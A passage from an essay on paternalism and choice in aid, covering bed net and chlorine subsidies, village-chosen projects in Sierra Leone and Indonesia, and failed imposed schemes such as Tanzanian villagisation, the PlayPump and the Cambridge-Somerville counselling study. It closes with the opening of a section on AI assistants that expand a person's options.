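Some of the benefit goes to neighbours, because treated nets kill mosquitoes that would have bitten other people, and people who avoid malaria cannot pass it on. Jarvis, Multerer and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Effects of Permethrin-Impregnated Bed Nets on Child Mortality*, reanalysed a trial in northern Ghana that randomly assigned 48 of 96 areas to get nets. Children in those areas were 17% less likely to die. In the areas without nets, child death rates rose by about 1.7% for every extra 100 metres from a household with nets. Cohen and Dupas cite a Kenyan trial in which households within 300 metres of villages with nets benefited as much as the villages themselves. At least one other trial found no benefit to neighbours.

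A family deciding whether to buy a net has little reason to count these benefits. Cohen and Dupas work out the subsidy that would correct for this:

subsidy per net = benefit to neighbours from a net in use × share of the extra nets that people hang up.

The right subsidy for bed nets depends heavily on whether people use them. Suppose a hung net is worth $10 to the neighbours and people hang 60 of every 100 extra nets they get because of the subsidy. The right subsidy is then $6, enough to cover the shop price of $4 to $6. If people hung only 20, it would be $2. Cohen and Dupas estimate that people hang 95% of the extra nets, with a margin of error that reaches down to 58%. The lower end seems more plausible, since only 62% of the women visited were using their nets.

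The family may also underestimate its own benefit. In an earlier version of the water analysis, Kremer and colleagues report that about 1.7% of young children in the untreated groups died each year. If chlorine prevents a quarter of those deaths, a community with 100 young children would lose one fewer child every two or three years. No parent could notice that by watching the neighbours. Even among the 15 trials in that version, only three showed a clear reduction in deaths on their own. A mother can notice less diarrhoea, but children who drink treated water still get ill from other causes.

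Even a woman who wants a net may not have 60 cents with her. Cohen and Dupas think a shortage of cash explains much of the fall in demand, since women who got free nets valued them enough to use them. Women on their first visit to the clinic were also more sensitive to price than those who had been before, perhaps because returning women knew what a net cost and had brought the money. If women were simply indifferent to nets, an earlier visit should have made less difference.

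Lack of cash is a weaker explanation for low chlorine use. *Can Simple Psychological Interventions Increase Preventive Health Investment?* reports that in Kenya a bottle that lasts a month or more costs about 0.2% of average monthly earnings, and most people know the product. Small hassles probably matter more. Someone treating water at home has to remember the chlorine, measure it, shake the container and wait before drinking. As Innovations for Poverty Action's *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water in Kenya* explains, a dispenser reminds people when they collect water, and much of the mixing and waiting happens on the walk home. Neighbours can also see who uses it, which adds some social pressure.

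Low demand could also mean that some people don't want the product. The net trial is good evidence against this, because women who would not have paid seem to have used free nets about as much as the others. The chlorine evidence is less clear, since 40% of households with free bottles did not treat their water. Some may have forgotten, and others may have disliked the taste.

An unconditional cash transfer would help with the shortage of money but not with the other problems. A woman with an extra $10 would still have no reason to count her neighbours' benefit, and she would still have to remember the chlorine every day. Information could correct her beliefs about the risk, but it would not give her a share of her neighbours' benefit. These limits give a donor a reason to provide the product itself, without assuming that poor people are careless with money.

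### Refusing a net and refusing chlorine

A household can leave a free bed net in its bag. Someone who dislikes chlorine can walk past a dispenser, because each person doses their own jug "with a small twist of her wrist", as Harvard Magazine's *Michael Kremer's Group Aims To Bring Safe Drinking Water* describes it. The giver has chosen what to subsidise, but the recipient still decides whether to use it. Neither the net nor the dispenser is paternalistic by Dworkin's test, since neither interferes with anyone's liberty.

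Chlorinating a shared water supply leaves households less choice than giving them nets or tablets. Pickering, Crider and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Field Effectiveness and Adoption between a Novel Automated Chlorination System*, tested a device in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that adds chlorine whenever someone works the handpump. They studied 20 housing compounds, where an average of 18 households shared a landlord and one or two pumps. Over ten months, 75% of households with the device had chlorine in their stored water, compared with 72% of those given free tablets and 6% of those given neither. Tablet use halved after staff stopped visiting to encourage it. Residents with the device needed no encouragement because it treated the water automatically, but they had to find another pump if they wanted untreated water.

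A family that sleeps without a net can pass malaria to its neighbours, which is a good reason to pay for the net. But it is a poor reason to force the family to hang it, because the neighbours' protection comes mainly from many people using nets, and one refusal adds little to their risk. Cohen and Dupas cite an estimate that strong community-wide benefits require at least half of people to be covered. Free distribution might achieve that coverage without compulsion.

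When a household refuses treated water, the people most at risk are usually its own children, who drink what their parents give them. Protecting them is not paternalism toward the parents. But treating the water at a shared pump also takes away the option of untreated water from an adult with no children who knows the risk and prefers it. The treatment is paternalistic if the giver's only reason is that adult's health, but not if the reason is to protect the children who share the pump. Even then, it needs to be worth the inconvenience to the adult.

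Only 10% of the mothers interviewed in Dhaka thought untreated pump water made their families ill, although tests found faecal bacteria in 75% of the pumps. A soft paternalist would warn them and respect their decision. Pickering and colleagues came close to this by holding meetings about chlorine and getting written consent from every household and landlord. But a city water company could not treat only the water of customers who agreed.

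Asking the group does not fully solve the problem. One Dhaka landlord withdrew his compound, mainly because of objections to the taste, before the device had added any chlorine. His tenants went without treated water whether they wanted it or not. A shared pump needs one decision for everyone, and leaving the water untreated is also a decision. Treating it is more restrictive, though, because tenants can add a chlorine tablet to untreated water more easily than they can remove chlorine from treated water. This favours dispensers where people will use them, and automatic treatment where they won't and the water is dangerous enough.

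### When one choice suits almost everyone

Researchers had tested both products repeatedly before agencies handed them out on a large scale, so the agencies had good reason to trust them. Nearly everyone where they were distributed also faced the same danger. Cohen and Dupas cite research in nearby districts suggesting that a pregnant woman could get as many as 230 infective mosquito bites in 40 weeks. A family knows far more than an agency about its debts, its land and its children's schooling, but this knowledge helps little in deciding whether to sleep under a net.

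A mistake also does little harm, since a household that doesn't want its net loses almost nothing and the donor loses a few dollars. Unwanted chlorine is a greater burden because the household has to put up with the taste, so the giver needs better evidence that the water is unsafe. A new house in a new village can suit one family and ruin another, and a family can't set it aside as it could a net.

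The need for free nets can also shrink as more people receive them. In the Kenyan trial, 37% of the women surveyed had already received a free net in the previous year. If an agency keeps giving nets to such families, each additional net may protect fewer people, so the agency may do better to ask who still needs one.

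## Village projects chosen by residents

Each family can decide whether to use a bed net, but a road or a school, like the shared pump in Dhaka, requires one decision for everyone. Since the 1990s, many donors have left that decision to residents, an approach called community-driven development. The donor gives a village a grant, and the villagers choose what to build and manage the work. Mansuri and Rao (2013) put the World Bank's spending on local participation at almost $85 billion over a decade in *Localizing Development*, the Bank's review of more than 400 papers and books.

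A village grant gives options to the village, but not necessarily to each household in it. When a family wants a well and gets a road, its neighbours have chosen the outcome for it.

### The argument over participation

The best-known case for participation is *Rural Development: Putting the Last First* (1983), by the British development scholar Robert Chambers. He argued that experts misjudge rural poverty because they visit villages near good roads, travel in the dry season and talk mostly to men and local leaders, so they rarely meet the poorest people. He also argued that they undervalue what farmers know about their own land. Chambers later promoted methods that let villagers do the analysis themselves, for example by drawing maps of their fields on the ground and ranking their problems. Like Mill, he argued that people know their own circumstances best. He also wanted to shift power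 to people officials usually ignore.

Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected the critics' case in *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001). Some critics argued that outsiders keep control. The agency runs the meeting and decides what it can fund, so villagers learn to ask for what is on offer, and the agency can then present its own plan as their wish. Others argued that public meetings favour people who already have power. A tenant is unlikely to contradict her landlord in front of the village, so the "community's choice" may be the choice of a few leading men.

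How far the first criticism applies depends on how much the agency lets residents decide. An agency that only consults residents asks what they want but can overrule them. An agency that offers a menu lets them make a binding choice, but whoever draws up the list can leave off what they want most. Residents who control the money can choose a project that nobody listed or that the agency dislikes, bargain with the builder, and spend any savings on something else.

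### Grants and meetings in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002. Hereditary chiefs had long run village affairs and largely excluded women and young men, and many scholars thought young men's resentment had helped cause the war. With World Bank funding, the government set up a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in the Krio language) to give villages money and practice in making decisions more democratically.

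Each village received $4,667, about $100 per household. Facilitators helped it set up a development committee and a bank account. They spent about a day a week there, or roughly six months in total over three and a half years. Villages used the money for latrines, school repairs, community centres, seeds, goats and training in trades such as carpentry.

GoBifo gave villages control of the money, but with conditions. A ward committee and the district council had to approve each village's plan. At least one of the three signatories on the bank account had to be a woman, and staff released each instalment only after seeing evidence that women and young people had taken part.

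Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, tested GoBifo in 236 villages. A computer assigned 118 to the programme and 118 to no programme. In 2009, as the projects ended, the researchers gave every village three things and watched how people made decisions when GoBifo's rules no longer applied. The first was vouchers for building materials, which worked only if the village added $2 of its own for every $1 in vouchers. The second was either a carton of batteries or bags of salt, and villagers chose between them at an open meeting. The third was a large plastic tarpaulin.

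| Result in 2009 | No programme | GoBifo |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a development committee | 46% | 86% |
| Village has a bank account | 8% | 79% |
| Village has a working latrine | 46% | 67% |
| Village has a working midwife post | 8% | 25% |
| Village used the building vouchers | 54% | 52% |
| Women who spoke at the gift meeting | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The differences in the first four rows are very unlikely to be due to chance, while those in the last two easily could be. GoBifo villages also had more small traders, and their households owned more. Little money seems to have gone missing, since villagers confirmed 86.5% of the 273 payments the researchers checked.

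But the habit of deciding together did not spread to other decisions. With or without GoBifo, about 25 women came to the average gift meeting and only two spoke. In two villages the chief chose between salt and batteries in under a minute without asking anyone. After four years of practice, villages were also no better at raising money for the vouchers, even though they could have resold the materials at a profit.

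Casey and her co-authors agreed with the project's staff in 2005 on what GoBifo was supposed to change, and fixed their detailed measures before analysing the results. This matters because they had 334 measures, and they show that they could have picked a handful to claim either that GoBifo weakened village institutions or that it strengthened them. Taken together, the measures of participation, trust and cooperation showed an improvement of only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

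### Who held power, and who benefited

Chiefs and older men probably kept control of the new committees. In both groups of villages, about 88% of committee chairs were men and about half were chiefs or elders. Women gained some posts, serving as treasurers in 57% of GoBifo committees, compared with 31% elsewhere. Casey and colleagues contrast this with India, where reserved seats on village councils gave women real authority over public budgets, and spending moved towards what women wanted. GoBifo encouraged chiefs to include others but did not reduce the chiefs' authority.

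Economists call it elite capture when powerful people take control of aid or its benefits for themselves. Chiefs who dominate a decision do not always keep the benefits. Most villages stored the tarpaulin at the chief's house. Five months later, 86% of the villages that had used it had done so for a public purpose, such as drying the village's rice, and fewer than 3% of all villages had patched one person's roof with it. These figures may understate elite capture, because the researchers handed over the tarpaulin in front of everyone, and a chief who receives aid privately may be less generous.

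Who chose the site of a latrine may not matter much to a family that needs one. But GoBifo also aimed to give women and young men a say in village decisions, and distributing benefits fairly does not achieve that.

### The villages in 2016

Critics of the first study said that four years was too short because institutions change slowly. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, therefore returned to all 236 villages in 2016, eleven years after the programme began. GoBifo villages averaged 3.5 working facilities from a list of 12, compared with 2.5 in the other villages. About two-thirds of the original gain in facilities, economic activity and project organisation had lasted. For comparison, Casey and colleagues cite a study in Kenya, where nearly half of the wells built by a European donor had stopped working within a decade.

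Participation, trust and cooperation were now 0.07 standard deviations better in GoBifo villages. This effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. There was still no clear improvement in the inclusion of women and young people. A 2022 reanalysis by Anderson and Magruder also found some positive effects in the 2009 data, so GoBifo probably changed village institutions slightly.

The later results also reflect more than the original grants. From 2010 the programme gave another $1,300 to each of 60 GoBifo villages, and it kept staff on the payroll until at least 2016. The first phase cost about $2 million, and the second cost nearly $3 million.

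Before analysing the new data, the researchers asked 126 people to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected village institutions to improve by about 0.25 standard deviations, nearly four times the actual effect. Almost half of the economics and political science faculty predicted no improvement, which was too pessimistic.

### Meetings and votes in Indonesia

The GoBifo study compared villages that had the programme with villages that got nothing, so it could not separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the money. Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) came closer by changing only how villages chose. It covered 49 villages in Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program, which paid for small public works. Each village proposed one project for everyone and a second that only women chose.

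In all the villages, small meetings in each hamlet produced the list of possible projects. In 32 randomly chosen villages, people then picked from the list at village meetings, which about 48 people typically attended, mostly officials and hamlet representatives. The other 17 villages held a vote. Ballots showed a picture of each project, every hamlet had a polling station in it or nearby, and about 800 people voted, 79% of those eligible.

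Voting hardly changed what villages chose as their general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the winners in villages that voted and 61% in those that held meetings, and water and sanitation made up 12% and 13%. There were some changes in location, with voting favouring smaller and more central hamlets. Yet people in villages that voted were much happier with the result:

- The share who felt that the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher.
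- The share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher.
- The share who were satisfied with the programme as a whole was 13 points higher.

They were also about 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or something else to the work.

Voting made more difference to the women's project, which became more likely to go to a poor hamlet. But the kind of project moved closer to what village leaders wanted, often a road. Olken suggests that better-off people had shaped the nominations in poor hamlets. A poor woman might then vote for a road near her home because a water supply on the other side of the village would be no use to her. The vote shows the weakness of choosing from a menu, because it gave poor women more power over the final choice but not over what went on the ballot.

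### Does choosing have value in itself?

If people are happier with much the same project because they voted for it, some of the benefit of choosing comes from taking part rather than from getting a better result. The pattern of satisfaction supports this. Both men and women voted on the general project, and both were happier with it. For the project that only women chose, women's satisfaction rose on several measures, while men's showed no clear change. The gains also remained when Olken accounted for the type of project, its location and whether it was a person's first choice.

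Satisfaction may also have risen because village leaders promised favours in return for votes. One village head persuaded a hamlet to support its neighbour's project by offering to lobby for a road there later. People in villages that voted were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them. But only two people in the whole survey said they had been offered anything, so promises probably explain little of the increase in satisfaction.

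The experiment is good evidence that taking part matters to people, at least at first, but weaker evidence about control. One vote among 800 almost never decides the result, so each voter mainly gained recognition as someone whose view counted. The villages that held meetings were also choosing for themselves through representatives, so the comparison does not show how people would have felt if an official had chosen. Olken surveyed people before any building began, and satisfaction might fade once people have lived with the same road for a few years or seen their proposal turned down. A forum of representatives from several villages decided which proposals to fund, and it approved only 12 of the 49 general projects.

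The result also gives some support to Cooke and Kothari's critics. If a vote makes people more satisfied with a project that would have won anyway, an agency could hold a vote between two projects it already favours and cite residents' satisfaction as proof that the village was in charge. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor test of who has control. A better test is whether residents ever choose something the agency would not have chosen, and whether the agency then pays for it.

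### Other countries and the cost of taking part

The pattern in Sierra Leone is fairly typical. Casey and colleagues report that trials in Afghanistan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo produced broadly similar short-run results, and that a 2018 review of such trials found better local infrastructure but little change in institutions. Congo's results were the weakest. Eight years after that programme began, researchers found that some of the construction had lasted but found no effect on public services, living standards, the inclusion of marginalised groups or local institutions.

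One reason may be that donors are trying to create a kind of participation that usually develops without them. Mansuri and Rao distinguish organic participation, which citizens organise themselves and sometimes direct against the government, from induced participation, which officials organise through a project. A women's group that has fought for a clinic already has leaders and allies, whereas a committee that villagers set up to qualify for a grant may have little reason to meet once the money is gone. They argue that induced participation needs long-term support, honest monitoring and a willingness to learn from failure, and conclude that it works best when an effective central government supports it and citizens press for it.

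That support is expensive. For every dollar of grants, GoBifo spent about $1.14 on training, management and monitoring. No village received a grant without facilitators, so we do not know whether the facilitators made the building projects better. If they did not, the programme could have paid for many more latrines by holding fewer meetings. Residents also give up their time, and an unpaid afternoon is harder on a labourer who needs the day's wage than on a landowner.

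Voting can spread the time spent choosing projects more fairly among villagers. Olken estimates that each person spends about three hours at a meeting or ten minutes on a vote. With typical attendance, a meeting takes 144 hours of villagers' time in total and a vote about 135, but the vote includes about 17 times as many people. Somebody still has to print the ballots and run the polling stations. A village could draw up the list of projects in meetings, including separate ones for poor women so that better-off neighbours do not speak for them, and then make the final choice by vote.

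## Help that was imposed and failed

In the 1970s, Tanzania's government decided where people would live, whereas villagers in Sierra Leone and Indonesia could at least choose between a road and a latrine. The Tanzanian policy is one of the best-known failures of imposed help, along with a children's roundabout that pumped water in southern Africa and a counselling programme for boys in Massachusetts. The helpers made different mistakes in each case, and asking the people they meant to help would have exposed only some of those mistakes.

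### Moving a country into villages

Most people in rural Tanzania lived in scattered homesteads when the mainland became independent in 1961. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted them to move into villages, because the government could not build a school, a clinic and a water supply beside every farm. He also hoped villagers would farm together and share tractors. He called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood" in Swahili, and at first insisted that joining must be voluntary.

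Less than 5% of the mainland population, just over half a million people, had volunteered by 1970, according to African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020). Some villages that people had started for themselves seemed to do well. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott describes an association of fifteen communal villages in the south-west, which young members of the ruling party began setting up in 1960. Neighbours envied one village's school and mill, and Nyerere held that village up as an example. But when officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers objected that it meant a lot of work for no profit. In 1968 the authorities banned the association and seized its property. The villages had generous outside backing, so it is hard to tell whether their businesses were sound.

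In December 1973 Nyerere ordered all rural Tanzanians to live in villages by the end of 1976. An official who ran the moves in one district said that Tanzania could not watch most of its people lead a "life of death", so the state had to act as a father. This was paternalism by Dworkin's test, at least where officials acted for the villagers' own good.

Police, soldiers and militia loaded families onto lorries. Officials threatened to withhold famine relief from anyone who resisted, and burned many houses so people could not go back. Nyerere publicly regretted that some leaders had moved people to places without water or enough farmland, but denied that such cases were typical and did not stop the campaign.

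He reported that 2.0 million people were living in villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975 and 13.1 million soon afterwards. By his account, about 70% of the population had moved home in around three years. That figure is probably too high, because in some areas officials registered existing settlements as planned villages. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024) cites research that people usually moved no more than eight kilometres, though that is still a long way for a farmer to walk to their old field.

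### Farms and schools

According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Officials liked sites along main roads, which were easy to reach and supervise but often had poor soil. Some families relied on land that flooded every year for part of their crop, and had to leave it for higher, poorer ground. People who lived far from their fields could not guard them against pests. Crowding people and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock disease.

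Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere said that the 1.2 billion shillings it spent would have bought a cow for every family. The moves into villages were only part of the cause. A drought halved the harvest in 1974, after two poor years, and Scott concedes that it is hard to say how much the moves added to the shortage. Some of the imports came before the order of December 1973. The volume of imports rose fivefold while their cost rose thirtyfold, because higher prices and a weaker currency raised the cost per unit about sixfold.

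The government did deliver some of what it had promised. Carlitz and colleagues summarise a thesis by one of them, Philip Osafo-Kwaako, who found that living in an area the policy had reached was associated with better schooling and public services but lower consumption. In their own study, they compare people who were at primary school during the policy with people of other ages, in districts where more or less of the rural population lived in registered villages. About two decades after the policy ended, those who had been schoolchildren in the more affected districts identified more strongly with Tanzania than with their ethnic group. The researchers attribute this mainly to new political lessons in the schools. These former pupils were also less inclined to demand that the government answer to its citizens.

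Nyerere therefore got some of the schools and national unity he wanted, while many families became poorer. He may not have needed force to achieve those gains. He could have built schools and clinics where people already lived fairly close together and let others move towards them.

### What the farmers knew

Scott argues that the plans failed because the planners threw away knowledge they did not know existed. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, when to plant after a late rain and which crops protect each other. Much of this knowledge is unwritten and applies only to one place. Tanzanian farmers, for example, often grew coffee among bananas and beans. Government advisers wanted each crop planted alone in straight rows, which made fields easier to measure and inspect, despite growing evidence that some mixed planting was more productive.

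In an earlier scheme in what is now Malawi, colonial officials told farmers in the lower Shire Valley to plant on ridges to prevent erosion, and the farmers resisted. Researchers later found that the farmers were right. On the valley's sandy soil, ridges led to bigger gullies in the rainy season and dried out the ground in the dry season, which encouraged white ants to attack the roots.

Haste made things worse in Tanzania. During a trial run in 1970, planning teams had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign left them even less time. But Scott argues that even with more time and skill, the government could not have collected enough information to make the plan work. He thinks the experts had something to offer, but that the disaster came from their belief that nobody else knew anything useful. The same objection has little force against bed nets, which need far less local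 knowledge.

The government also had no reliable way to learn of its mistakes. Officials advanced their careers by reporting how many people they had moved. One had planned to proceed selectively but abandoned that plan when he heard that another region had nearly finished. At village meetings, officials mostly gave instructions. In his speeches, Nyerere quoted the impressive totals rather than the reports of dry wells and barren plots.

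Some historians think Scott's account is too simple. Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, objects that it reduces a varied and often contradictory policy to a state's wish for control. In 2008 Lal interviewed elderly people in three villages in Mtwara, in the south-east. Many remembered officials forcing them to move and promising services that never came. One man said the government had brought only fertiliser, which the villagers did not know how to use. But others had moved willingly before 1973, and some women said they felt safer with neighbours nearby because their husbands had often been away working. *Building a Peaceful Nation* (2015), a history of Nyerere's early rule, treats village settlement as only partly economic policy, and partly a way to establish the new state's authority locally.

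These accounts correct Scott on motives and on how people experienced the policy, but they do less to justify forcing people to move. A woman who wanted neighbours could have moved closer to them without anyone burning down a house. Lal also interviewed people who were still living in the villages more than thirty years later, so the interviews exclude those who had left.

The harm was hard to undo. Some people left as soon as they could, and the government repealed the law behind the villages in 1982, but by then many had lost their old houses and other people had claims on the land. *Operation Vijiji and its Aftermath* (2018), a study of one northern district, traces four decades of land disputes to the moves and the nationalisation of land. The planners had misjudged what a farming family needs. They also suppressed complaints and stopped people from leaving, so putting a village in the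 wrong place was disastrous for everyone in it.

### A roundabout that pumped water

The PlayPump was a merry-go-round that pumped water from a borehole as children pushed it round. The water went into a 2,500-litre tank on a seven-metre tower, and people filled their containers from a tap. Roundabout Outdoor, the South African advertising firm that developed it, planned to pay for repairs by selling advertisements on the tanks.

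Donors loved the idea. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then US First Lady, announced $16.4 million for it from American government agencies and two foundations. According to UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System* (2007), the plan was to install 4,000 pumps by 2010 and bring clean water to as many as 10 million people. Stanford Biodesign lists further awards of $10 million each from two American government programmes and $5 million from the Case Foundation, so accounts of the total differ. The rapper Jay-Z held a benefit concert, and Trevor Field, the businessman behind the pump, said on American television that it was "going to change the world", as The World (2013) reports.

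Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts. Serving ten million people with 4,000 pumps meant 2,500 people per pump. PlayPumps International, the charity promoting the device, advertised a flow of up to 1,400 litres an hour, but people in Mozambique told UNICEF that filling the 2,500-litre tank took about four hours, or 625 litres an hour. The table shows how long children would have had to play each day under three assumptions about how much water a person needs.

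| Water per person per day | Hours of play at 1,400 litres an hour | Hours of play at 625 litres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 litres (drinking only) | 3.6 | 8 |
| 5 litres (drinking and some cooking) | 8.9 | 20 |
| 15 litres (drinking, cooking and washing) | 26.8 | 60 |

At 15 litres per person a day, supplying everyone in the plan would have taken more than 24 hours of play a day, even at the advertised flow. Two hours of play a day at the slower rate would have supplied about 83 people. The pump could still have suited a small school, but it could not have served nearly as many people as planned.

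### The women who had to push

UNICEF's evaluators visited PlayPumps in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia in August and September 2007. The agency had helped introduce the pump in Mozambique, according to *Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique* (Erpf and Obiols, 2008), so it had no obvious reason to want bad news. The evaluators found real strengths: the pump broke down less often than ordinary handpumps, the water was unlikely to become contaminated at the pump, and rural children had few other places to play.

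When no children were around, adults, mostly women, had to push the roundabout themselves. Some women in South Africa and Mozambique did not mind, but all those interviewed in Zambia disliked it. In one Zambian community, adults paid children to "play". Some women and children vomited after spinning. Children fell off onto the concrete base, and one broke an arm.

At 63% of the Zambian sites, users said that nobody had consulted them properly and that they preferred the handpump the PlayPump had replaced. The charity's rule was to use boreholes where the old pump was missing, broken or in poor condition, so some of these handpumps may have needed repair. But repairing or replacing one would have been far cheaper. A PlayPump cost about $14,000, more than double its price two years earlier and enough for several boreholes with ordinary handpumps.

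The plan for maintenance also failed in Zambia. Three-quarters of the tanks there carried no advertisements, and people at 63% of the sites did not know whom to contact if the pump broke. One school waited five months for a tap to be fixed. UNICEF's percentages for Zambia all match multiples of one-eighth, so the evaluators may have visited as few as eight sites. Eight sites are enough to show that these problems occurred, but too few to measure how common they were.

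By 2010, even the PlayPump's strongest backers had accepted that its planned expansion was unrealistic, according to *The PlayPump* (2010) from Columbia's Earth Institute. *PlayPumps International*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that people never used the pump consistently over the long term, partly because it did not fit their needs.

The charity would have learned much of this in advance from one meeting with the women who fetched the water. They could have explained that they needed water early in the morning and during lessons, when no children would be playing. They could also have said which pump they wanted and asked who would fix it. But critics of participation warn that people may accept whatever a wealthy visitor offers for free, and nobody can know that pushing a roundabout will make her sick until she has tried it. It would have been more reliable to install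 a few roundabout pumps beside working handpumps and count how many people used each.

UNICEF similarly recommended keeping the PlayPump in a pilot phase outside South Africa, mainly in schools, and installing it only on boreholes that had never had another pump unless the users asked for it.

This failure was easier to reverse than Tanzania's, because workers could remove a roundabout and install a handpump. But the villagers had no control over the contractors or the advertising money, so they could not easily make this change themselves. They needed water at any hour from a pump they could get repaired, but the promoters had imagined that they needed a use for children's spare energy. Removing the old handpump made this mistake harmful, because people could otherwise have ignored the PlayPump.

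### Counselling in Cambridge and Somerville

Asking people what they thought would not have exposed the problem in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study. Richard Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, believed that friendship with a reliable adult could keep boys out of trouble. In 1935 he and his colleagues began collecting boys' names from schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police in working-class districts near Boston. They included average boys as well as difficult ones so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent.

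*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists sorted 650 boys aged 5 to 13 into pairs alike on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor, and the other got no special help. The random assignment had small lapses, such as keeping brothers in the same group. In 1942, wartime shortages, including petrol rationing, forced the staff to drop 72 pairs, which left 506 boys.

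The counsellors visited about twice a month, and boys stayed in the programme for an average of five and a half years. The counsellors taught the boys reading and arithmetic, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend church and summer camps, and advised their families. This was generous and sensible help by the standards of the time, and probably by ours.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the two groups, according to Northeastern University. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the late 1970s, when they were about 47. Those who had received counselling were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They had less prestigious jobs, and more of them had died before 35.

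Yet the men remembered the programme warmly, a contrast central to the findings of *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978). Their memories don't contradict the results, because a man could remember a counsellor who took him camping and helped him with arithmetic, but neither of them could know how his life would have gone without the counsellor. Only the boys left out of the programme by a coin toss could show what that life might have been like.

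Researchers still don't know why counselling would do harm. One theory is that troublesome boys encourage each other to misbehave when adults bring them together, for instance at a summer camp. The trial cannot test this, because the coin toss assigned boys to the whole programme and not to its separate parts.

### How solid is the finding?

McCord found records for 494 of the 506 men, so missing people are unlikely to explain the results. The coin tosses could explain some of them by having produced unequal groups. More of the counselled boys had absent fathers (31%, compared with 23% of the others), although fewer had unemployed fathers. McCord also examined many outcomes, so a few could differ by chance. But nearly all the reported differences pointed towards harm, which is harder to attribute to chance.

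The claim that counselling shortened lives is the weakest part. Welsh and colleagues searched for the men again 72 years after the programme and confirmed that 231 of the counselled men and 215 of the others had died. They found no statistically significant difference in survival and concluded that the earlier harm had not lasted into old age.

That conclusion is somewhat too reassuring. By then 88% of the men were dead, and once nearly everyone has died, the share who have died will be similar in any two groups. The timing of the deaths is a better measure. The counselled men died at a rate about 18% higher than the others, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher. This is consistent with no effect, but also with a serious one that 506 men were too few to establish. The evidence on early deaths is even weaker, since only 18 of the counselled men and 14 of the others died before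 40.

Welsh and colleagues did not re-examine crime, drinking or mental illness, so their results neither confirm nor weaken McCord's findings on those outcomes. The safest reading is that years of skilled attention did the boys no measurable good and may well have harmed some of them.

If it did, the harm came to light too late to undo, when the men were middle-aged. The boys' families could presumably have turned the counsellor away, while the Tanzanian villagers could not refuse the militia. But being able to refuse help protects people only if they can tell that something is wrong, and these families had every reason to think the programme was helping. McCord argued that such programmes should be tested in randomized trials, and Welsh and colleagues agree.

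### Failures are a selected sample

Writers chose these cases because the help failed, so we can't conclude from them that imposed help usually fails. Scott says in his subtitle that his book is about schemes that went wrong, so its lack of successes is not surprising.

A list of known failures can mislead when some failures get more attention than others. Suppose agencies run 100 programmes that impose an outcome and 100 that leave the choice to recipients, and 20 of each fail. Imposed programmes are often bigger and more public, so suppose writers hear about half of their failures but only a tenth of the others. Their list will contain ten failures of imposed programmes and two of the other kind, although both kinds fail equally often.

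A count of imposed help should also include its successes. Agencies chose to hand out bed nets and chlorine, and both probably saved many children. Counselling boys can also work. In *Early Lessons in Self-Control Bring Lifelong Benefits*, Pinker describes a later programme that coached highly aggressive boys. Among the coached boys, 55% dropped out of school and 21% had a criminal record, compared with 69% and 32% of those who were not coached. Adults picked the boys and the treatment both in this programme and in the earlier one in Massachusetts, so that alone cannot explain why the Massachusetts programme went badly.

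Programmes that gave people choices have failed as well. Tanzanians started scores of settlement and farming schemes in the 1960s, and Scott writes that most closed, including some that local people had begun on their own initiative. Part of this record reflects the authorities' judgment, since they shut the south-western villages for disobedience. But the planning sessions in Liberia let couples set their own priorities and still increased violence in the households most at risk, and village grants in Congo led to no detectable improvement in living standards.

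These stories are better evidence of how failures grow than of how often they happen. When people can leave a bad scheme, it tends to shrink as they go, which is how some of the Tanzanian schemes of the 1960s ended. Compulsion removes that check, but Scott thinks Tanzanians still limited the damage from the villages by running away, smuggling their crops and working as little as possible on the communal fields. Ethiopia's government copied the policy in 1985, using more force and moving people much farther, and Scott thinks it did far more harm. Drought and famine struck Ethiopia in the same period, though, so the comparison is rough.

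In a fairer test, researchers would take a donor's complete list of projects, sort them by how much choice recipients had without looking at the results, and then compare how often each kind failed and how bad the worst failures were. Even this could mislead if agencies impose help mainly where the problem is hardest, such as during an epidemic, so trials that assign choice at random, like the Kenyan comparison of cash with farm programmes, are better evidence than any collection of disasters.

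## AI assistants trained to increase a person's control

The PlayPump's promoters guessed wrongly what villagers needed from a pump. People who design AI assistants run the same risk, and have tried two ways to deal with it. An assistant can try to work out what a person wants and help bring it about, or, without guessing, it can do things that would be useful whatever the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or move the objects aside and let them walk.

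Moving the objects gives the person more options. Carrying the person is harder to classify. If the robot guesses the destination correctly, the person gets a result they had already chosen, only sooner, but if it guesses wrong, they get one they didn't choose.

### Guessing the goal

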